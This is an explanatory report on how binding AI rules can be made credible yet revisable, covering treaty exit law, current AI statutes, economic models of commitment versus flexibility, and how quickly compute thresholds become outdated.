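# Credible commitment and revisability in binding AI rules

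## How AI rules bind, and the ways they stop binding

Binding rules on artificial intelligence (AI) are treaties, statutes and regulations that oblige states or companies to limit the development or use of AI. Their drafters have to decide how hard the rules will be to change. Making a rule hard to change reassures others that it will last, but may keep a mistake in place for years. If a rule is easy to change or leave, the parties can update it as the technology develops, but they may also weaken or abandon it the first time a competitor presses ahead.

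Suppose the United States and China agree to ban the training of any AI model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted an agreement around this limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The limit would constrain developers immediately because, by the paper's figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much computation, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times.

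Each government then has two worries. The first is whether the other side will still keep to the limit in three years. This is a question of credible commitment, meaning a promise that others expect to be kept because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off. The second is whether the limit will still make sense by then, since developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of computation. This is a question of revisability, or how easily the parties can lawfully change, suspend or end the rule. An easy procedure for changing the limit would resolve the second worry but make the first one worse, because the parties could also use it to remove the limit.

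The American and Chinese governments each fear, with good reason, that the other will cheat secretly and that a third state will overtake them both while the cap binds them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries halted but nobody enforced the halt on the rest of the world, they think the next closest developer would likely catch up in a couple of years.

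Companies and their investors rely on AI rules too. A company that pays for audits and security fears a repeal that would reward rivals that did not. It also fears a sudden tightening after it has built a data centre, as do the investors who funded the building and cannot recover their money. The public has the least say, but it has a stake in both the loosening and the tightening of rules. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a study of how such agreements might end, Finke (2026) expects companies to work hard to meet the formal conditions for loosening a limit, whatever the intent behind those conditions. He also expects that someone may work to keep the limit in place after safe development has become possible.

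### Treaties, statutes and delegated change

A treaty is a written agreement between states, or between states and bodies such as the European Union, that is binding under international law. For most large treaties, a state first signs and later consents to be bound by ratifying, which often requires a vote in parliament. It becomes a party once it has ratified and the treaty has entered into force. Years can pass between signature and ratification. The United States signed the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main code on how treaties work, in 1970 and has never ratified it, although it accepts much of it as customary law.

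A legislature can usually repeal a statute that an earlier majority passed, even if the statute forbids repeal, because it can repeal that clause too. The US Supreme Court accepted this principle for general legislation in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), but in the same case it stopped Georgia from taking back land that an earlier legislature had sold. Contracts and constitutions can therefore bind a legislature in ways that an ordinary statute cannot. Law made at a higher level can also bind it. For example, no national parliament in the EU can repeal the EU's AI Act, because only EU institutions can change an EU regulation.

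Rules that rest on one official's signature are weaker still. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

Lawmakers can also use delegated change, in which the main text stays fixed but empowers another body to alter an annex, a threshold or a definition. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, found three examples. The AI Act classifies models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as posing "systemic risk" and leaves the EU's AI Office to revise that figure. Biden's order gave the same job to the Secretary of Commerce, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have given it to a state agency.

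### The default rules for leaving a treaty

Most treaties have their own clauses on how they end and how parties can leave. For those that don't, the Vienna Convention supplies defaults, and Finke identifies three of its articles as the ones that would matter for an AI agreement.

Under Article 54, a treaty can end or a party can leave either as the treaty provides or at any time if all parties consent. Finke's scenario is a cap on training computation signed by China and the 32 members of NATO. Any one of these 33 parties could stop the others from ending the treaty by consent.

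Under Article 56, a party may not withdraw from a treaty that mentions neither termination nor withdrawal unless the parties evidently meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. The United Nations Charter, as Finke points out, has no termination clause. Drafters who wanted an AI limit to be permanent could likewise leave out an exit clause, although lawyers could still argue over what the "nature" of an AI treaty implies. A state that successfully argued for a right to withdraw would have to give at least twelve months' notice under the same article, three times the period Finke recommends for an AI agreement.

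If technical progress overtook a treaty, a member government would probably invoke Article 62, which sets strict conditions for relying on a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the extent of their remaining obligations. Finke believes one likely case would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

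That seems doubtful. Negotiators who discuss the danger beforehand have foreseen it, and an outsider's progress makes keeping a cap more disadvantageous without changing what the cap requires. The International Court of Justice has also read Article 62 narrowly. In 1997 it ruled on Hungary's attempt to get out of a 1977 treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. Hungary cited, among other things, advances in environmental knowledge. The Court answered that such advances were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty's clauses had allowed the parties to take account of them. A government that cited unexpectedly fast progress in AI would probably get a similar answer, so it cannot count on Article 62 to release it from a badly drafted treaty.

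### Five lawful ways out, and breach

A rule can lawfully stop binding in five ways:

- Amendment: the parties or the legislature change the text, and the old duty shrinks or disappears.
- Expiry: the rule reaches its end date and nobody renews it. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, ran for ten years. The two governments extended it once, for five more, and it has now lapsed.
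- Withdrawal: one party leaves, usually after a notice period, as the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002.
- Escape: a party suspends an obligation for a time, under conditions stated in the treaty, and stays a member.
- Reinterpretation: those who apply the rule read the same words differently. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broader reading of the ABM Treaty, under which it could have tested space-based missile defences.

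Reinterpretation is the hardest of these for outsiders to notice, because it needs no vote or notice period. Compute thresholds are vulnerable to it. Scholefield and colleagues note that experts disagree about whether to count only the main training run or also the computation developers use to improve the model afterwards and to run it. A regulator who chose the narrow count would in effect raise the limit without changing the number in the law.

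Breach is the sixth way out, and the only unlawful one. States often breach a rule instead of formally leaving it. Finke found that no state has ever used the withdrawal clause of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet Boris Yeltsin, as Russia's president, admitted that the country had violated the convention. Under the Paris Agreement, 194 parties owed new emissions plans by February 2025, and only 57 had submitted one by that September. A state can also accuse another party of breach to justify suspending its own participation. Russia did this with New START before the treaty expired, alleging that the United States was not complying.

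For this reason, Finke advises against making lawful exit too hard. He argues that a state that has changed its mind about the risks of AI is more likely to cheat if it sees no permitted way out, especially where the other parties have no technical means of stopping it. His argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives rather than data on treaties with and without exits.

### What binds in December 2026

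The broadest AI law in force is the EU's AI Act of 2024. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and bans the practices in the top level. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, takes effect this month. The EU added it through the AI Omnibus, a 2026 package of changes to the Act, which shows that amendments can tighten a rule as well as loosen it. The Act's rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

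The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the only AI treaty meant to be legally binding. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened it for signature in September 2024, but it is not in force. It needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the European law journal eucrim. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 21 signatories and one ratification. The EU made that ratification on 15 May 2026, after the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101 (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and China has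 not signed.

Entry into force would not change much for frontier AI, the most capable models at any given time. Article 3 of the convention excludes national defence and most research and development on systems not yet available for use. It also does not require parties to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. Article 16 requires each party only to "assess the need" for a ban where it considers a use of AI incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Council of Europe explains that the convention is technology-neutral so that it can last, and the drafters achieved that durability by including few commitments that a new model could upset.

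The convention's rules for private companies are looser still. Each party declares how it will deal with them and may amend its declaration at any time. The EU declared that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act. Its commitment to other countries about private AI developers therefore depends largely on a law that the EU can rewrite without those countries' agreement.

The United States has no federal equivalent, but three states have filled part of the gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from 1 January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes an Illinois statute that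 will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. All three are ordinary statutes, so a later majority in each state can repeal them.

### Proposals for a treaty on frontier AI

No treaty limits the development of frontier AI, but several governments said in September 2026 that they wanted binding rules. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked states at the UN General Assembly to explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention sets out principles and creates institutions first, and leaves detailed duties for later, as the UN's climate convention did. The proposal has no draft text. Balakrishnan did not want a halt to development because he thought it was too late for one, given the rivalry between the great powers and the money at stake for companies.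 In the same week, more than 20 countries and the EU signed a declaration, led by Finland and Norway, that called for binding international oversight of frontier models.

Ten days before the speech, Harold Hongju Koh and Beatrice Walton, two international lawyers at Yale, argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that warnings from the heads of AI companies require urgent international efforts to regulate the technology. Koh was the State Department's Legal Adviser from 2009 to 2013, and Walton is a visiting lecturer.

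Two proposals are much more detailed than anything the diplomats have produced. One is by Scher and three co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades. They assume a coalition led by the United States and China whose members trust each other so little that the agreement has to rely on verification. They concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

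Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, presented his study at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026. He adopts the idea of a compute cap and assumes that its members fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He also assumes that they cannot switch off one another's AI development, so they keep to the cap mainly because violating it would damage their reputation. He recommends an initial five-year term and a right to leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

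## A model of the trade-off between credibility and flexibility

Finke's five-year term and four months' notice are one answer to how hard it should be to leave an AI agreement. Economists have studied the general question since the 1970s, mostly for central banks. A central bank that promises low inflation wants people to rely on the promise, but it also wants room to respond to economic shocks. A government that promises to limit AI development faces much the same trade-off.

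### Time inconsistency

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, proved that a government that always picks the best policy available at the time can end up with worse results than one that ties its own hands. One of their examples is a flood plain where, all things considered, nobody should build:

1. The government announces that it will not pay for dams there.
2. People deciding whether to build can see that, once houses are standing, protecting them will be worth the cost.
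3. They build.
4. The government pays for the dams.

The announcement fails even though nobody is foolish and the government wants what is best for its citizens throughout. By step 4, keeping its word would do more harm than breaking it, and people can work that out at step 2. In their other example, a government promises patents to encourage inventors. Once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it, so the government has a reason to cancel the patent. Inventors who expect this will not bother to invent. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy to announce today is no longer the best to carry out once others have relied on it.

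The general argument needs only two periods. People make decisions x₁ and x₂, the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and the welfare of society, S, depends on all four. By the time the government chooses π₂, people have already made decision x₁. A government looking for the best policy at that point sets

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government that could bind itself beforehand would also count the effect that expectations about π₂ have on x₁. That adds a term to the left-hand side:

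(∂x₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The two policies are the same only if this extra term is zero, which happens when early decisions do not depend on the later policy or do not affect welfare. Neither condition is likely to hold for a rule that people plan around.

Inflation was the case that made the argument famous, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) gives it as a formula. Unemployment falls below its natural rate, u*, only when inflation is higher than people expected, and α measures how strongly it falls. The policymaker would like to get unemployment down to a fraction k of u*, and puts a weight γ on avoiding inflation. Workers and firms know all this and expect the inflation they get. Unemployment therefore stays at u*, while inflation settles at

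α(1 − k)u* / γ.

Suppose the natural rate of unemployment is 6%, the policymaker aims for half of that, and α and γ both equal 1. The country then has 3% inflation every year, and unemployment stays at 6%. With a binding promise, it would have had the same unemployment and no inflation. The problem persists in newer models. In *Monetary Policy without Commitment*, Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues found a large loss of welfare when a central bank cannot commit.

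Rival states are worse off than the government and citizens in the flood plain example, because their interests conflict from the start. If two states agree to cap training computation and one closes its largest data centre, the other then gains more from breaking the cap, because its rival needs longer to respond. Investors face a similar problem, known as hold-up, when a government changes the terms after they have built.

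Kydland and Prescott suggested laws that delay when policy decisions take effect. A notice period in a treaty has a similar effect. But the Academy points out that such rules have to be simple in practice, so they cannot allow for unforeseen events. If those events are bad enough, a country can do better with no rule.

### A strict guardian and a costly override

Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed a compromise: hand the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts (1998), in *The trade off between central bank independence and conservativeness*, give a compact version of his model. The public puts a weight of 1 on inflation and χ on unemployment, while the central banker puts 1 + ε on inflation. With ũ as the natural rate of unemployment, θ as the effect of surprise inflation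 on unemployment, and σ² as the variance of economic shocks, the results are:

- average inflation = χθũ / (1 + ε)
- variance of unemployment = [θ(1 + ε) / (1 + ε + χθ²)]² × σ²

A stricter central banker (a higher ε) lowers average inflation but lets more of each shock through to unemployment. Setting χ and θ to 1 and ũ to 4% shows the exchange:

| Extra strictness (ε) | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches unemployment |
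|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 50% |
| 1 | 2% | 67% |
| 3 | 1% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% |

The first increases in the extra weight add a lot of credibility and later ones add very little, which is why Rogoff concluded that the best extra weight is large but finite. Eijffinger and Hoeberichts show that the best weight gets smaller as shocks get bigger. When they tested the theory on 19 industrial countries, only one of the four influences they expected to matter, the benefit of surprise inflation, was statistically significant. The size of shocks was not. Rogoff's model is therefore better as an argument about what countries should do than as a description of what they have done.

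For AI, the counterpart would be an agency that is allowed to revise a compute threshold and whose head worries about accidents more than most voters do. Such an agency would keep the threshold when companies complained, but it would also be slow to relax one that had stopped making sense. It would need independence as well as strictness, because in Eijffinger and Hoeberichts's model policy depends on the two multiplied together. An agency that is twice as strict but half as independent would produce the same policy.

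One objection is that a government can take back what it has delegated. When President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, for example, he also ended the Secretary of Commerce's power to revise its reporting threshold. Piga summarises an argument by the economist Jensen that governments can always renegotiate the delegation once people have formed their expectations, so the original problem returns. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, report a similar complaint about contracts that penalise central bankers for inflation, which is that the government people did not trust in the first place has to enforce them.

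Lohmann (1992) built the possibility of interference into the design. The government may override its strict central banker, but only at a fixed cost, c. Lossani, Natale and Tirelli (1996), in *Macroeconomics and Politics Revisited*, set out the condition that the central banker has to meet to avoid this:

government's loss under the bank's choice − government's loss under its own choice ≤ c.

In an ordinary year the central banker and the government would choose similar policies, and the central banker does as he or she likes. In a severe crisis their choices are far apart, so the central banker moves towards the government's choice, just far enough that an override is no longer worth its cost. The government never uses its power to override, but policy is still firm in normal times and flexible in emergencies. In Lossani and colleagues' version, the inflation rate stays within √(c/(1 +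 τ)) of the government's preferred rate, where c is the cost of an override and τ is the government's own weight on inflation. Quadrupling c therefore doubles how far the central banker can depart from that rate.

New Zealand's government can override its central bank in an economic crisis, and the UK Treasury can instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances". Mihov and Sibert nonetheless think Lohmann's result requires too much. The government has to choose both the central banker's preferences and the override cost precisely, and people have to believe that it will intervene in a real crisis and at no other time. Lohmann's later *Why Do Institutions Matter?* examines what makes such arrangements hold and traces commitment to audience costs, the penalty a government faces from those watching when it goes back on its word.

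### When a simple cap is the best rule

Another approach is to remove some options and leave the rest open. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied which choices to leave available to a person who will learn later how much they need to spend, but expects to be tempted to overspend. A rule that depended on real need would be ideal, but nobody else can check that need.

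The best rule always includes a minimum level of savings, or equivalently a cap on spending. Amador and colleagues also worked out when a cap is enough by itself, with complete freedom below it and no exceptions above it. Broadly, the likelihood of a need must not drop too steeply as the need gets larger. A cap is enough, for example, if every level of need in the range is equally likely.

Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected part of this by showing that the best contract sometimes includes "money-burning", a penalty that destroys value instead of passing it to somebody else. For example, a person with an unusually large need might be allowed a larger sum on the condition that some money is wasted. This is unattractive in a contract, but it resembles what happens when a state leaves a treaty and loses reputation that no other state gains.

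An AI law along these lines would let a regulator set a compute limit anywhere below a ceiling that only the legislature could lift. Governments already do this with their budgets. Of 80 countries that Halac and Yared (2014) discuss, 60 had a limit on the deficit, 60 a limit on debt and 25 a limit on spending. Some had formal escape clauses, but France and Germany simply abandoned their rules in 2003. A cap needs a penalty for breaking it, and somebody has to decide how large the penalty is.

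### A worked example

Take an agreement with a single exit cost, c, that a member pays on leaving, whatever its reason. Each year one of two things happens to a member:

- With probability p, circumstances change and the rule no longer fits. Keeping it would cost the member an amount x, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. If the member leaves, the others lose nothing.
- Otherwise the rule is still sound, but the member is tempted. It could gain an amount t, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, by leaving. The others would lose 12.

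The member leaves whenever its gain is larger than c. The exit cost counts as a real loss, like the money-burning above.

When circumstances have changed, the member bears x if x is below c, and pays c if it is above. That averages c − c²/40. A tempted member leaves if t is above c, and everyone together loses 12 − t + c. Averaged over all temptations, including those the member resists, this comes to 7 − 0.2c − 0.05c². The expected loss per year is therefore

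p(c − c²/40) + (1 − p)(7 − 0.2c − 0.05c²) for c up to 10,

and p(c − c²/40) from 10 to 20, because a cost of 10 already stops every temptation. At 20 nobody ever leaves.

| Chance of change (p) | Free exit (c = 0) | c = 5 | c = 10 | No exit (c = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.60 | 4.68 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.4 | 4.20 | 4.60 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.50 | 4.56 | 3.75 | 5.00 |

Where change is fairly rare, the exit cost should be just high enough to keep members from giving in to temptation. At p = 0.2, raising it from 0 to 10 cuts the loss by almost three quarters. Raising it further only keeps members bound by rules that no longer fit.

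At p = 0.4, an exit cost of 5 does more harm than either free exit or a ban on leaving. Half of the tempted members still leave, harming the others and incurring the cost, and members with a good reason to leave incur it too. In this example, no cost between 0 and 10 is best at any value of p. A compromise between a state that wants easy exit and one that wants no exit could therefore be worse than either state's proposal.

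Flexibility is worth more when change is fast. Once p rises above about 0.48, free exit does better than an exit cost of 10, because the agreement is out of date so often that the protection is not worth having.

The result also depends on who gets the money. If a leaving member paid its 10 to the other members as compensation, the payment would cancel out across the group, and at p = 0.5 the expected loss would fall from 3.75 to 1.25, well below the 3.5 under free exit. So if the parties can collect the payment, rapid change in the field is a weaker reason for free exit than the table suggests.

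### Where the assumptions fail

The example has one exit cost for both kinds of departure because outsiders cannot tell them apart. If they could, members would let each other leave an outdated rule without penalty and set a penalty high enough to deter opportunism, and the expected loss would be zero. Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005) study the same problem in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, where a central bank knows more about the economy than the public does. With AI, a government leaving a compute cap might argue that better algorithms had made it useless, while its rivals concluded that it wanted to get ahead. Mihov and Sibert expect little agreement even on what counts as an extreme economic crisis, although economists have long measured such crises.

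The government might also be sincere and wrong. Suppose tempted members overestimate their gain by half. With an exit cost of 10 and p = 0.2, a third of them leave, and the expected loss rises from 1.5 to about 5.1, not much better than free exit. Raising the exit cost to 15 would stop all of them from leaving and reduce the loss to about 1.9. When change is rare, then, setting the exit cost too low is a much worse mistake than setting it too high.

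A bigger worry is that the prize for winning an AI race could exceed any exit cost that law can impose. If the temptations and the harm to others are ten times larger, so that gains run up to 100 and the others lose 120, but the exit cost stays at 10, nine out of ten tempted members leave. The expected loss in a year of temptation is then 67.5, against 70 with free exit, so the exit cost barely reduces it. A government that believed the first country to build superintelligence would dominate the rest might well see its choice in these terms and give little weight to its reputation as a treaty partner.

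The parties also can't guarantee the right-hand column of the table by choosing it. A state can breach a treaty that forbids withdrawal, and the exit cost then depends on what the other parties manage to impose. Helfer warns in *Flexibility in International Agreements* that exit terms that are too onerous can lead to widespread violations if compliance becomes unexpectedly burdensome, or can stop states from agreeing at all. Finke gives a similar reason for keeping lawful exit open.

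### How one exit leads to the next

So far each member has decided alone. In a race, one departure makes the next more attractive, because those who stay fall further behind. If five states would gain 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 by leaving, and the exit cost is 8, only the first has a reason to go. But if each departure adds 2 to what the remaining states would gain by leaving, the first departure raises the second state's gain from 7 to 9, so it leaves too. Together, the two departures raise the third state's gain from 5 to 9, and so on until every state has left.

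Small changes in the model's numbers can change the outcome. With an exit cost of 9, the first state stays and so does everyone else. If instead each departure added only 1 to the others' gains, the first state would leave and the other four would carry on without it. The member closest to leaving therefore matters most, and an agreement that would suit the average member can still collapse. The exit cost may also shrink as states leave, because fewer remain to punish the next one. If Scher and colleagues' six-month estimate of the American lead is right, the remaining members would have little time to react.

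An agreement can start to unravel before any state leaves. Helfer notes that states that would prefer to cooperate invest less in complying if they fear that their partners will quit. In *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, Obstfeld (1991) showed how such fears can be self-fulfilling. He modelled a government that keeps its exchange rate fixed but can devalue if it accepts a political penalty. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages. Those wages cause unemployment while the exchange rate stays fixed, so the government becomes more likely to devalue.

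In one of Obstfeld's examples, the same exit cost, set at the theoretically correct level, produces two stable outcomes. Either people expect devaluation to be rare and the government devalues in 13.5% of periods, or they expect it to be common and the government devalues in 44.6%. Obstfeld measured the harm by how much bigger economic shocks would have to be to do equal damage under a perfectly credible rule. The figure was 190% for the good outcome, 216% for never devaluing, and 265% for the bad outcome. He concluded that a rule with no exit may be better where the bad outcome is a serious risk.

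States that expect a compute cap to fail might likewise stockpile chips and keep their research teams together, which would make abandoning the cap easier and more rewarding. Obstfeld's numbers come from a model of wages and currencies, so they cannot show how likely this is, but they show that a well-chosen exit cost does not guarantee a good result.

### Whether states design agreements this way

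*The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) argues that states deliberately shape their agreements to fit the problems they face. It predicts that flexibility increases with uncertainty about the state of the world and with the severity of disputes over who gains what. Similarly, in models of trade agreements, escape clauses help governments that are unsure of their domestic support.

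The claim about uncertainty matches the bottom row of the table, where frequent change makes easy exit the better choice, but it leaves out temptation. Negotiators of an AI agreement would face both great uncertainty, which favors easy exit, and enormous temptation, which favors making exit difficult. The claim does not establish which should take priority.

There is decent evidence that states respond to uncertainty. Koremenos (2005) tested this in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, using a random sample of agreements about economics, the environment, human rights and security. States were more likely to choose a fixed term when the future was uncertain and when they disliked risk, and less likely when a fixed term had large drawbacks.

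Scholars disagree about whether an agreement's duration shows how serious the parties are. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared two kinds of American agreement: treaties, which need the Senate's consent, and executive agreements, which do not. Treaties signed between 1982 and 2012 stayed longer on the official list of those in force, and he concluded that they signal a stronger commitment. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, replied that he had left out how long the parties meant each agreement to last, and that an agreement that disappears from the list may have served its purpose. She compared it to a patient who stops going to hospital because the broken leg has healed.

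Koremenos's best example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas for a limited period. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. The parties could not have agreed on permanent quotas, but they could accept a division that they would renegotiate. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% between the first and last agreements. The United States has also ratified the convention against racial discrimination, which has no end date, but Koremenos says the coffee agreements arguably demanded more of the country.

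Of the 234 agreements in her dataset, 76 involve the United States, and among those the executive agreements were far more likely to deal with uncertain matters and to have a fixed term. This is a good reply to Nyarko because it offers another explanation for his result. But the figures cover how states write agreements and do not show that states keep short promises better than long ones. The coffee case comes closer to showing this, because cooperation survived several renegotiations over about 25 years. However, coffee importers had no race to win by refusing to renew. A state that was ahead in AI when a five-year cap expired would have much more to gain from refusing.

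## How quickly AI rules go out of date

In the worked example above, the best exit cost depended on how often a rule stops fitting its circumstances, which was an assumption. Researchers can roughly estimate this rate for compute thresholds, which are the amounts of training computation above which a rule applies.

### What a compute threshold measures

A threshold is set as a number of operations in a training run. Nvidia's H100 AI chip can do very roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so 100,000 of them would do 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

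Legislators use the operation count only as a stand-in for how dangerous a model will be, since larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, when the department recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. An operation count does well on all three. A developer can work it out in advance from its chips and schedule, but can't learn how much a model knows about bioweapons until the model exists.

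The main thresholds differ by a factor of 100, partly because crossing them has such different consequences. The oldest one below comes from a draft treaty in Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*.

| Rule or proposal | Threshold | Above the threshold | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk" and adds duties | The Commission can also designate models below it, for example for their benchmark results or number of users |
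| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Transparency duties | More duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ | Ban on training | Approval and monitoring from 10²² |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ | Ban on development and use | Regulation from 10²¹, and a ban on human-level AI however developers build it |

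### Sixfold gains in efficiency

To measure how fast developers learn to get the same capability out of fewer operations, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability, C, rises with the logarithm of its training computation, F:

C = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation improves a model's capability, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. Comparing different sizes of Meta's Llama models within the same family, where the training recipe stays the same, gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

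If a cap of 10²⁶ operations stays unchanged for two years, developers will then need only one thirty-sixth of the computation for the same result, so a model trained at the cap could do what would have required about 3.6 × 10²⁷ operations at the start. To hold capability at its original level, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the five-year term that Finke recommends, the computation needed for the same result would fall by a factor of nearly 7,800.

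The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because Ho and colleagues could measure k in only three families. They report a range from no gain to a fiftyfold gain a year. The Llama 3.1 models alone imply a gain of about twentyfold, but the researchers distrust that figure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of threefold.

There is also reason to think progress under a cap would be slower. Ho and colleagues assume that efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, because they lacked the data to test this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an analysis in which researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6, or roughly 9% a year, for improvements that work at any size. If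 developers could not build larger models, some of the gains that depend on scale might never arrive.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What a model at 10²⁶ matches after two years | Cap that would keep capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 times | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 8.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 times | 9 × 10²⁶ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 20 times | 4 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 × 10²³ |

The value in the first row is probably too low for a cap as high as 10²⁶, because developers at that level already benefit from most of the improvements that need scale. That value deserves more weight for a ban at 10²⁴. Any value near the middle rows would still leave a treaty badly out of date before its first renewal.

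Drafters have tended to copy earlier computation thresholds and overlook their age. Almost two years after Biden's order, California adopted its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The bans proposed by Miotti and by Scher and colleagues are also two years apart, and both start at 10²⁴. If the computation needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year, the later version of each rule permits models that would have needed over 30 times as much computation when the earlier version appeared.

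### Frontier models below the frontier threshold

Jared Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the leading AI developer Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of Anthropic's Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He was responding to OpenAI's proposal to base limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He also wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from algorithmic progress, and that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computation Claude models used.

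According to a clarification relayed in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve problems. Leaving out that stage would have been the easiest explanation for such a low number. Another commenter in the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov, noted that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

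This matters for SB 53, which defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company becomes a frontier developer, and so comes under the law, once it has started training a single model of that size. But it has to publish a report on a new model only if that model is above the threshold. A developer could release one of the best models in the world, trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, without having to publish a report on it. If the developer had never trained anything larger, it would not be a frontier developer.

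The revenue test cannot solve this problem, since it only narrows the group of companies with the heaviest duties. A law needs another criterion to cover capable models trained with little computation. The AI Act lets the Commission designate a model on other evidence, and its threshold of 10²⁵ operations is already ten times lower. Developers can calculate whether a model will cross that threshold, but the Commission's power to designate models below it leaves them with less certainty.

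Thresholds based on money go out of date even faster. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered some fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The bill adjusted that amount for inflation, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. If efficiency also improves sixfold each year, a fixed budget would buy the equivalent of almost eight times as much computation as the year before.

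Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports that critics worry companies will deliberately stay just below 10²⁶ operations. At the central estimate, companies would lose little by doing so, because one that wants what 2 × 10²⁶ operations can achieve today could wait less than five months and achieve it with half the computation. Anthropic had no need to try to avoid the law, and nothing in Kaplan's statement suggests that it was trying to.

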